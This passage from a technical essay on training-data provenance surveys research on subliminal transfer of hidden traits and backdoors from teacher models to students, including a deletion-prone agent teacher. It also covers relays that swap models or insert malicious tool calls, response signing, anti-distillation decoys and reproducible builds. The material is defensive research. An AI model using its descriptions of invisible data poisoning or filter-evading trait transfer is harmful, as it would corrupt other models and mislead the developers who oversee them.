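Suppose the teacher chooses deletion when a task mentions old records but not when it mentions load tests. The filter will remove the tasks about old records, leaving gaps that only a deletion-prone teacher would have left. An inspector who reads the surviving plans one at a time will correctly pass each one, but will miss the information in which plans are missing, because no individual record shows it.

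The results partly fit this idea. If the paper lists its seeds in the same order throughout, the student with 64 surviving plans was the most destructive (59.8%), followed by the one with 127 (37.8%) and the one with 245 (8.8%). Eight of ten conditions showed the same trend, which could still be chance ($p = 0.109$). Dang and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that a strongly biased teacher both loses more plans to the filter and has more bias to pass on. In the 14B and 32B models, the habit transferred even though the filter kept most of the data, so transfer can't require heavy filtering.

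Selecting which data a student trains on can be enough to corrupt it, as the logit-linear selection described earlier showed for preference data. A model that scores runs may also pass on its own traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden trait reached a student through the judge's scores alone.

Developers should therefore keep the plans their filters reject, which in this experiment revealed far more than the plans that passed. A teacher that brings up destruction in 39% to 84% of its plans for harmless tasks is abnormal, and anyone who logged the rejection rate for each task and compared it with another teacher's would have noticed before training a student.

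### How general is the effect?

Most of these experiments, including Dang and colleagues', train the student with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex a change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. In their tests, transfer first rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with an empty one. This dependence offers little protection for agents, which usually see the same system prompt in training and in use.

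In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that steering vectors explain this transfer. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. A system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like one, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learns a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher while it generated data, almost all of the transfer disappeared.

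On this account, the vector changes what the teacher talks about, which a filter can remove, but it also has arbitrary side effects, such as changing which numbers the teacher chooses. Those side effects survive the filter, and a student can infer the vector from them only if its internal representations match the teacher's. That would explain why the base model matters. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

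Several results don't fit this pattern. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning when the teacher's bias comes from a steering vector rather than a prompt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports transfer under full fine-tuning, but only with plain stochastic gradient descent, not with the more common AdamW optimiser. In contrast, Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed even under LoRA. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, question the steering account itself, because in their tests the students of steered teachers imitated the vector but the students of prompted teachers didn't.

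*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that LoRA strengthens the effect by keeping the student near its starting weights. This position seems the most sensible, and it would fit the theorem, which holds only near those weights.

The training recipe is not a reliable safeguard, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes two Llama models that learned almost nothing of the trait from prompted teachers under the standard LoRA recipe. Both picked it up when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or when they trained only the token embedding table. The trait was already in the data, so a dataset that is harmless under one recipe may be harmful under another.

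Choosing a student from a different model family is probably better protection, because Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between models than within one. The protection isn't complete, since Draganov and colleagues report that their attack works regardless of which model produced the data and which model trains on it. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they often do in a good set of agent tasks.

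### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

If the trait is in the data, it may be possible to read it out. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method called SALVE, which looks for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. In theory, no prompt $s$ makes the teacher's responses $y$ to the queries $x$ more probable, on average, than the prompt $s^*$ that the teacher really had:

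$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

Nobody can search every possible text, so SALVE first trains a block of adjustable numbers in place of the prompt. It then has the model express the result in words, sentence by sentence, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. On number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal, while standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also identified the trait in lists from which students had learned nothing. But in these tests it used the teacher's own base model, and developers don't have those weights when the teacher is a closed model.

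Egan and colleagues look at trained students instead. One teacher generates data for several unrelated tasks, and the investigator fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. What the copies learn about their tasks will differ, but the teacher's trait should change all of them in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in weights and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

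$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

which shrinks the directions in which the copies disagree. Subtracting this direction from another student removed its animal preference without harming its work. Exaggerating it made the student mention the animal in reply to questions about other things, which shows an investigator what the trait is without any prior guess. Egan and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and a habit that appears only with a trigger may well break the assumption that the trait shows up evenly across tasks.

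*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight lens" that needs only one trained student. The lens translates the change in the student's weights into words, and it identified the trait of nearly every student tested.

In all these studies the researchers planted the traits themselves, most often a favourite animal, and none of the studies used agent trajectories. A clean result from SALVE on 4,000 customer-service runs would be weak evidence that the runs carry no hidden trait, because a single prompt tends to capture only the most obvious feature of a dataset, which here would probably be the shop's rules.

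### Testing the teacher before collecting data

Dang and colleagues conclude that developers should test how both the teacher and the student behave on ambiguous tasks, rather than rely on inspecting the data. Testing the teacher takes little extra effort because the developer already needs access to it, and a bias that is invisible in filtered plans can be obvious in the teacher's own behaviour. If a teacher acts destructively on a share $q$ of ambiguous tasks, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss this behaviour is $(1-q)^n$. Twenty tests would miss it about 1% of the time if $q$ is 20%, but about two-thirds of the time if $q$ is 2%.

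Deciding what to test for is harder. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how students' preferences shifted across 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could shift its student more towards green than towards emerald. If a teacher is prone to deletion, the tests for its student should probably include other irreversible actions, such as closing accounts or issuing refunds. A teacher with a backdoor will also pass every test that lacks the trigger.

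A test result also applies only to the teacher as it was during the test, with those weights and that system prompt. In the owl experiment, the trait comes entirely from one added instruction, so a provenance record that gives only the model's name would be accurate but would not reveal the problem. The record also needs to include the teacher's system prompt, any fine-tuning, and the base model, which largely determines which students are at risk. If a model card lists the generator as "Undisclosed", a buyer cannot tell which students those are. Even a thorough test does not help if a different model responds once collection begins, and a developer who reaches her teacher through a relay may not notice the switch.

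## How can a trainer know which model really wrote a response?

An API response includes a model name, but the sender fills it in. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often the name is wrong at shadow APIs. These are unofficial relays that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the provider doesn't sell it, without disclosing where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

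In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight models on each of three services. At 11 of them (45.83%), the answers resembled a different model more than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but unusually loosely. The researchers chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, so the rate may not hold for the other 14 services, let alone for the documented commercial relays that many developers use.

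### What a fingerprint match is worth

The test behind these figures is LLMmap, a fingerprinting method by Pasquini and colleagues. It sends questions chosen to make models answer differently, converts the answers into a point in space, and picks the known model whose reference point is nearest.

Matching a response to the nearest reference point always returns some model, even when the true model isn't in the database. Two services offered a "GPT-5" whose nearest reference point was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5. The official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference point. Yet the two services' models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 9 billion parameters could hardly score that high, so the services probably weren't running GLM-4-9B. They may have been running a stronger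 model that the database lacked, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings.

These are all 11 mismatches:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
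| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Only four of them involve models from two different developers. Serving DeepSeek-Chat in place of DeepSeek-Reasoner would at least save a service money, because it skips the long reasoning. But a reseller has no obvious reason to give GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini, so some of these results may come from confusing closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identity without proving it, and that a mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended.

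They also measured the method's errors on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain 11. For a single relay, what a failed test means depends on how likely substitution was beforehand. If that probability is $\pi$, then

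$$P(\text{substituted} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.03\,(1-\pi)}$$

A failed test raises the probability from $\pi = 30\%$ to 93% for an anonymous reseller, but only from $\pi = 1\%$ to 24% for a reputable relay. A probability of 24% is reason to test again, but not to accuse anyone.

Checking the quality of the answers may not reveal a substitution. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was wider on AIME, at 3.3% against 14.4%. A trainer worried about hidden traits might pick GPT-4o-mini to teach a Qwen2.5 student, partly because subliminal learning is weaker between model families. If her relay actually serves Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher and student may share a base model, and she loses that protection without knowing it.

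### Comparing samples of answers

Another kind of test doesn't try to name the model at all. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, takes answers to the same prompts from the relay and from the official API and checks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. The tester computes some measure of difference $T$ between the two sets. She then pools the answers, deals them at random into two new sets, and computes the difference again, repeating this $B$ times to get $T_1, \ldots, T_B$:

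$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If the relay serves the same model, the real split is no different from a random one. A small $p$ means that few random splits produced a difference as large as the real split did, which is evidence that the relay serves a different model.

Zhang and colleagues ran 66 such comparisons on the shadow APIs, and the test found a difference in 40. On the endpoints they controlled, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions, many more than LLMmap did. It can miss a substitute whose answers are statistically close to the real model's, such as a neighbouring version.

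The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the equality test on AIME problems at all three services and failed it at all three on two sets of harmful requests. LLMmap identified the model correctly everywhere, but the model's accuracy on medical questions was 83.8% at the official API and about 37% at each of the services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's thinking budget to save money. If so, the AIME answers should have differed too, since reasoning should matter most there, but a test with only 30 problems could easily have missed a difference. Whatever the cause, a trainer using these services would have recorded the right teacher and still received much worse demonstrations than she thought she was buying.

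A rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the relay. For each prompt, the tester also collects a batch of answers from the authentic model, scores every answer by a fixed rule, and ranks the relay's answer within the batch. If the relay serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. Bunching near one end indicates a different model. The prompts can be the trainer's own tasks, which makes it hard for a relay to detect the test and serve the authentic model only while it runs. The test can't detect differences that don't affect the scores, and the batches are expensive unless the tester can run the model herself.

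All three methods need something authentic to compare with. A trainer who uses a shadow API because the provider won't sell to her can't collect a baseline herself, but she could use someone else's fingerprint database. If the teacher's weights are public, a better option is to rerun the model on the recorded outputs.

The results also apply only to the answers in the sample. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one relay in a survey began changing its responses only after 50 requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with at least 24 LLMmap queries, and that relay would have passed every one. They also recommend repeating some of these daily or every few thousand requests, which improves the chance of noticing a later change of model.

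### Changes on the way back

The relay that waited for 50 requests was altering the model's output, not swapping models. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which covered 28 paid relays and 400 free ones collected from public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into tool calls, and 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait. A relay can do this without breaking in because it already handles the traffic unencrypted. Help Net Security adds that a request can pass through several relays in a row, and the user sees only the first.

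Nine in 428 is about 2%, from a sample weighted heavily toward free services. The survey counted injected code and misused credentials, not poisoned training sets, but the same access is enough to poison a training set. For example, if the teacher calls the return tool for the kettle, a relay could add a second call that sends the customer's address elsewhere. The developer's program would run both calls, the tools would return genuine results, and both calls would appear in the saved trajectory as the teacher's actions.

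Distribution tests are poorly suited to catching a relay that alters only a few responses. In the experiments described earlier, 100 poisoned runs out of 4,000 were enough to corrupt the student. If each run contains ten teacher responses and the relay alters one in each poisoned run, it alters 100 of 40,000 responses, or 0.25%. A random sample of 600 responses, as many as Zhang and colleagues used for their controlled equality tests, would include 1.5 altered ones on average and none 22% of the time, which is too few for a comparison of distributions to detect.

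A relay can also make its changes harder to detect. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test relay that alters a tool call and then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text to fit. Fingerprinting that text identifies the right model, because that model did write it. In their experiments, Model Equality Testing still flagged 54.2% of the rewritten runs, when it should flag about 5% of honest ones, although the paper calls such responses statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The test probably flagged them because the model was answering a different request, to polish a draft, which affects the text somewhat. However, the test can't identify which call the relay changed, and it would do worse if the relay altered only an occasional response. The extra request also roughly doubles the tokens used on an altered turn, so a developer who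 pays the provider directly could compare the bill with her logs.

Success filters don't help much here. In one experiment, the relay weakened the security of solutions to programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness. Detectors that read the code also did badly. The best caught 30% of the altered solutions with false alarms capped at 5%. The altered code was plausible and contained nothing that depended on who had written it.

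### How a provider could sign its responses

If the provider signs each response before it reaches the relay, the developer can check that nobody has changed it since. But even honest relays reorder fields, alter spacing and reassemble streamed text, so a signature over the exact bytes would fail every time. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, which signs only the parts of the response that determine what the agent does. It places a gateway in front of the model and a small program, called the shim, beside the agent.

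1. The shim signs the outgoing request $q$, and the gateway checks that signature before passing the request on.
2. The model's response has two parts: prose, and the part that the agent's software acts on, $c$. The gateway reduces $c$ to a standard form $\kappa(c)$, which contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason that the model stopped.
3. The gateway computes a short digest of this form with a hash function $H$, and combines it with the session number $s$, the turn number $t$ and a digest of the request. It signs the result:

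$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

4. The relay forwards the response. It can still read the model name and other fields that it needs for routing.
5. The shim reduces the response it received to the same standard form, recomputes $b$, and lets the agent act only if the signature is valid and everything matches.

The signature still holds if the relay lists the refund method before the order number in the kettle call, because the standard form is the same. If the relay changes the order number, the digest changes and the shim rejects the call. The session and turn numbers prevent the relay from reusing an old signed response, and it can't sign a new one without the provider's private key.

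The relay could instead delete the signature and present the response as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. The shim therefore needs a rule, set in advance, that treats a missing signature on this route as a failure. It gets this rule and the provider's public key through a channel the relay doesn't control, either the provider's website or the signed installation package. The scheme fails if the relay also supplies that package. Otherwise, the relay can only refuse to forward the response, which the developer would notice.

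In tests on new-api, a popular open-source relay program, the shim rejected every altered response, including 353 from APPS. It accepted all 694 honest responses in a separate benchmark. The shim added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per response, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer, which comes to about two minutes for 40,000 responses. The honest traffic included reordered fields and changed spacing but not reassembled streams or conversion between providers' formats. Relays that combine several providers often have to convert formats, so the shim may reject some of their honest responses.

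A trainer would want a signature that covers more of the response than sign-c does. An agent in use acts on tool calls, and the prose is mostly for people to read, but a student model also learns from the prose and often from the teacher's reasoning. A relay could plant a trigger phrase or a bias in the text around the calls without invalidating the signature. Signing the prose as well isn't a simple fix, since Luo and colleagues found that it made the shim reject every reformatted response. A trainer can repeat a failed run more easily than a user can wait for one, but repeating runs doesn't help if they all fail, so she would need a relay that passes text through unchanged.

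The scheme also has an optional encryption layer that protects the whole message body, including the prose. This would keep the relay from editing the text, but encryption of this kind normally proves a message's authenticity only to the two ends of the connection. If the developer later sells her 4,000 trajectories, the buyer can check a signature himself but has to take her word for the encrypted part. An ordinary direct connection to the provider removes the relay and most of these problems, so it is the obvious choice for anyone who can use it, but it also leaves her with no proof to show a buyer.

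### Whether any provider signs

Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the model and the client, though a provider may have started signing responses since then. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post revised in October against the paper's full text, adds that none of the four agent frameworks in the study, including Claude Code and Codex, checked the integrity of responses. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that client-side checks reduced the harm from altered responses but did not fully prevent it. They too call for guarantees from the provider.

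Signing responses seems technically easy for providers. A signature takes almost no computation, and a provider could send it in a single response header that existing software would ignore. But providers may have little commercial interest in doing so. Shadow APIs break their terms of service, and they have little reason to make those APIs safer to use. A provider that would rather people didn't collect training data from its models has even less reason to help them certify it.

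### When the provider alters its own output

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Much of what they sought was agent behaviour, such as tool use and coding. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful to unauthorised distillers without making the service worse for ordinary customers, but it did not describe those safeguards.

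A few weeks later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, which gave some idea of what such a safeguard might be. The code contained a switch for anti-distillation measures. When the switch was on, the client requested that Anthropic's server add decoy tool definitions to the system prompt, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a model would collect polluted data. Only the client's code leaked, so it doesn't show what the server did with these requests, how often it added decoys, or how they affected the model's answers.

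If the server did add the decoys, a trajectory saved by the client would lack part of the prompt that the teacher received. The teacher might call a tool that doesn't exist, or avoid one that does, and the record wouldn't show why. This is the same problem as the altered system prompt, except that here the provider makes the change.

More recent measures mostly withhold information instead of adding false information. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes protections for its models' exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also scans the arguments of tool calls for leaked reasoning before returning them. Withholding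 threatens data quality less than decoys do, since a missing part of a record is easier to notice than a false one. But if the provider returns a summary of the reasoning, a dataset that labels it "the teacher's reasoning" is wrong, even though every word came from the provider.

The providers' reasons are mostly about safety and national security. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as bioweapons development, and that distillation weakens export controls by helping foreign laboratories catch up. It also objects to competitors acquiring its capabilities at a fraction of the cost, though it acknowledges that laboratories commonly and legitimately distill their own models. The law may not help much. LawAI points out that a provider would struggle to call ordinary outputs trade secrets when anyone with an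 account can obtain them, which may be one reason providers turn to technical measures.

Critics object to measures against distillation. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to tell when an agent is going wrong. The measures may also fail to stop the people they target. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation stop working once the copier trains the student further. They also improved reasoning as much with data that current APIs readily provide as with attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning.

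Providers have evidence that copying has become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes these methods as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. However, the estimate measures how much data distillers got, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that they may need less than defenders assume.

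Restricting access seems easier to justify than using decoys. Blocking a correctly identified fraudulent account affects only that account, whereas a decoy affects anyone who records the output and is most likely to catch people who don't know about it. In the leaked code, the client requested the decoys, so a determined distiller could have stopped requesting them. A company that kept logs of its own Claude Code sessions would have had no reason to check for them.

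Provider signatures would not expose any of this. Luo and colleagues designed sign-c assuming that the provider is honest, and the provider's gateway signs whatever the model returns. If the provider adds decoys behind the gateway, the digest of the request still matches what the developer sent, and a call to a nonexistent tool comes back with a valid signature. The signature would also be valid if the provider quietly replaced the model with a cheaper version under the same name.

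## What do reproducible builds and build attestation prove, and which parts of a data pipeline can use them?

A provider's signature shows who sent a response, but not how the provider produced it. Software users have long had the same problem. Anyone can read an open-source program's code, but most people download a compiled version, a file of machine instructions that someone else's computer produced from that code. If an attacker controls that computer, they can add code before the distributor signs the file, and the signature will still be valid.

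Engineers verify a software build by repeating it on another computer and comparing the results, or by having the build machine sign a statement of what it did. Both methods work for some of the steps that turn a teacher model's runs into a training set.

### Repeating a build

The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The environment includes details such as the compiler's version and configuration. The distributor decides which of these details matter and which files must match. People compare two builds by comparing the files' hashes, or digests, which differ if even one bit of the files differs.

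Two builds of the same program often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* identifies dates and times as the biggest cause, since many build tools record the current time in their output. The project's SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting gives tools a fixed time to use instead. For tools that don't support the setting, a clean-up program can remove the dates afterward. Another option is a library that intercepts requests for the time and returns a false one, but in the Tor Browser this interacted badly with parallel compilation and made the builds differ.

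File order is another cause. Reproducible Builds' *Stable order for inputs* explains that most filesystems don't guarantee the order in which they list a directory, so two archives of the same files can have different hashes. Sorting the names first solves this only if both computers sort in the same way, which depends on their locale (language and region settings). In Reproducible Builds' example, the French locale ignores case when sorting, while the "C" locale sorts by byte values and is always available.

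Compilers may also record the directory in which a build ran, and Reproducible Builds' *Build path* lists flags that replace it with a fixed name. Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* recommends avoiding random numbers or starting the generator from a predetermined seed, the number that determines all its later output.

Anyone repeating the build also needs to know the original environment. Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* describes the "buildinfo" files that several projects produce for this purpose. The Linux distribution Debian shares these files separately from its packages and usually signs them. Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) describes rebuilderd, a program that uses them to check the packages Debian distributes. For each package, it recreates the recorded environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with Debian's file. Five or six installations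 of rebuilderd were checking Debian packages in May 2026. Levsen, who presented the project's main installation, asked for more so that users wouldn't have to rely on him alone.

### How much software is reproducible?

Levsen reported that in forky, the Debian release then in preparation, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors could be rebuilt exactly, as could 98.3% of packages that are the same on every processor. In a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages for PCs as reproducible. Gevers, of Debian's release team, points out in a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team*, that users mainly need to know whether someone can reproduce the files they actually install, which is what Levsen's figures measure.

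Debian now nearly requires reproducible builds. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software controlling entry to the next release would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing packages that stop being reproducible. The team still grants exceptions. The work leading to this policy took more than a decade, and Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility.

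Builds are much less reproducible in projects that haven't done this work. *No Snake Oil*, by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, examined 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, according to Reproducible Builds' *July 2026 report* (2026). Two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores harmless differences, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source as equivalent to the originals. A training set needs a stricter standard because the student model also learns from spacing and field order, so a difference that is harmless in a program could carry information in data.

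Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched the originals, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A developer who wants her dataset to be checkable in three years should store copies of everything her pipeline downloads, because links may stop working.

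### What a matching hash is worth

If an independent rebuild matches, the distributed file came from the stated source and tools, unless someone corrupted both builds in the same way. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users, emphasises that rebuilders must be independent. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of three rebuilders. If these chances are independent, he compromises all three with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. But if he also has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in software that they all run, the probability can't fall below 1%, however many rebuilders there are. This is a reason to be a little cautious about relying on five installations of the same program as independent checks. A corrupted compiler is a similar problem, since every rebuild that uses it can contain the same hidden code.

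A match also doesn't mean that the program is safe. Levsen says that insecure software is still insecure when someone builds it reproducibly. Similarly, a matching hash is evidence that a dataset was generated faithfully, but very little evidence that the data is harmless.

### Signed statements about a build

Some builds are hard to repeat, or nobody outside the company has the source. An attestation can help here. It is a signed statement that a given process produced a given output from given inputs. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a common format for the statement, with three main parts:

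- The subject identifies the files that the statement is about, by their digests. A name is optional, and renaming a file makes no difference.
- The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as a record of a build or the result of a security scan.
- The predicate contains the details of the claim.

The signer is identified outside the statement, in an envelope that holds the statement and one or more signatures, according to the documentation for the security tool DevGuard. A reader can use the signatures to check who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but still has to decide whether the signer could know that the claim is true.

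SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets out how much care should go into making such a statement about a build. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. These are the levels in SLSA's *Build* track:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build ran, which may be unsigned | Mistakes; anyone can easily forge the record |
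| L2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| L3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build, for example by an insider or another customer of the platform |

The step from L2 to L3 matters because a build runs whatever commands its author wrote. If those commands could read the signing key, they could sign a false record. At L3 the user still has to trust the platform. SLSA's approach is to examine a few platforms closely so that software can check their many outputs.

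A SLSA level describes one build and not the components that went into it, so an L3 program can contain L0 parts. The build platform lists those components on a best-effort basis, so the list may be incomplete. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that called for a complete list of dependencies, no outside inputs and a reproducible build. The current version leaves out that level, though it may return.

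Sigstore, an open-source project, handles the signing. With ordinary signatures, somebody has to protect a secret key for years. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, its client program instead creates a new key pair for each signature. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that account. The client signs the file and discards the private key. The file's digest, the signature and the certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Someone who downloads the file checks the signature, the certificate, the log entry and whether the account is the one they expected.

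The log entry is also evidence that the file existed by a certain time. If a developer logs the digest of her raw runs on the day she collects them, she can't quietly replace them a month later. Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol noted on the Reproducible Builds mailing list that most record-keeping rules, including Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, require companies to keep logs but don't require that outsiders be able to verify them.

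According to Sigstore's *Security model*, an attacker who takes over someone's account can sign as that person. The false certificate then appears in the log, but Sigstore doesn't watch the log for its users, so the attack may go unnoticed if nobody else does.

### SolarWinds and xz

Two well-known attacks show where these measures work. SolarWinds sells network-monitoring software to companies and governments. Attackers got into its build system and installed a program that inserted malicious code during each build, while the source code the developers saw stayed clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates and sent them to thousands of customers before anyone discovered the attack in December 2020.

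An independent rebuild from the clean source would have produced a different hash, and reproducible builds exist to reveal that kind of mismatch. But SolarWinds' software was closed source, so outsiders couldn't have rebuilt it. The company would have had to share its code or maintain a second, separate build system, which would likely be prohibitively expensive, according to SLSA.

The malicious updates had valid signatures, so checking signatures would not have exposed them. An attestation might not have exposed them either, because if the attackers controlled the platform that wrote the record, the record could have listed the right source and platform and passed every check. SLSA claims only that its higher levels make such a platform harder to take over and its records harder to forge. That seems right, but a customer who received an L3 record from a compromised platform would still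 have had no way to tell that the platform was compromised.

The xz attack put a backdoor in the source of xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became a maintainer who could publish releases. In early 2024 they published two versions with the backdoor. The release archives contained a build script that differed from anything in the project's public repository, and the script extracted hidden code from what looked like damaged test files. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on his machine had become slightly slow.

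Debian built its packages from those archives. A rebuilder who started from the same archive, in the same environment, would have run the same script and got the same backdoor, so the hashes would have matched. A build attestation would also have been true, and Sigstore would have correctly recorded that a genuine maintainer signed an official release.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. A newer service, Debaudit, checks Debian's source packages, one step before the build, according to longform.social. Such comparisons can be laborious. Li, Jiang and colleagues, whose *VCAligner* also appears in the July report, tried to match 2,984 Python packages to the exact code version behind each release. Following version labels, the usual method, seemed to work for 85% of them, but the rest left more than 10 million code changes to examine. Their own method,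 which compares file contents, reduced that to under 65,000. Even a perfect comparison could have missed a more patient attacker, because the test files were already in the repository and a maintainer could have added the script there too. Review by a second person might have stopped him if the reviewer had understood what the files did.

The poisoned logging tool in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments resembles the xz attack more than the SolarWinds attack, because the attacker changes the input to the process and every later step works correctly on bad input. A relay that edits the teacher's tool calls is closer to SolarWinds, since it interferes with the process itself. A trainer can detect the relay by comparing answers only if she can get the same answer from the teacher again.

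### Sorting the stages of the pipeline

Many steps in making a training set are ordinary computing, and the methods from software apply to them almost unchanged. Others depend on a model's random choices or on something outside the developer's control. For the 4,000 customer-service trajectories, the stages divide like this:

| Stage | Why two runs might differ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Random draws | Fix the seed and save the list |
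| System prompt and tool descriptions | Inserted dates or names | Save the exact text sent |
| Container image | New package versions, timestamps | Fix every input by its hash, and fix the time |
| Rule-based filter | File order, locale, library versions | Sort explicitly and run it in the saved image |
| Tokenisation | A different version of the tokeniser | Save the tokeniser with the data |
| Packing | Shuffling, file dates, user names in archives | Fix the seed and remove the extra details |
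| Teacher's answers | Random sampling, changes by the provider | A plain rebuild fails |
| Live tools and websites | Their contents change | A plain rebuild fails |
| Simulated customer | Random sampling | A plain rebuild fails |
| Model-based judge | Random sampling, a new model version | A plain rebuild fails |

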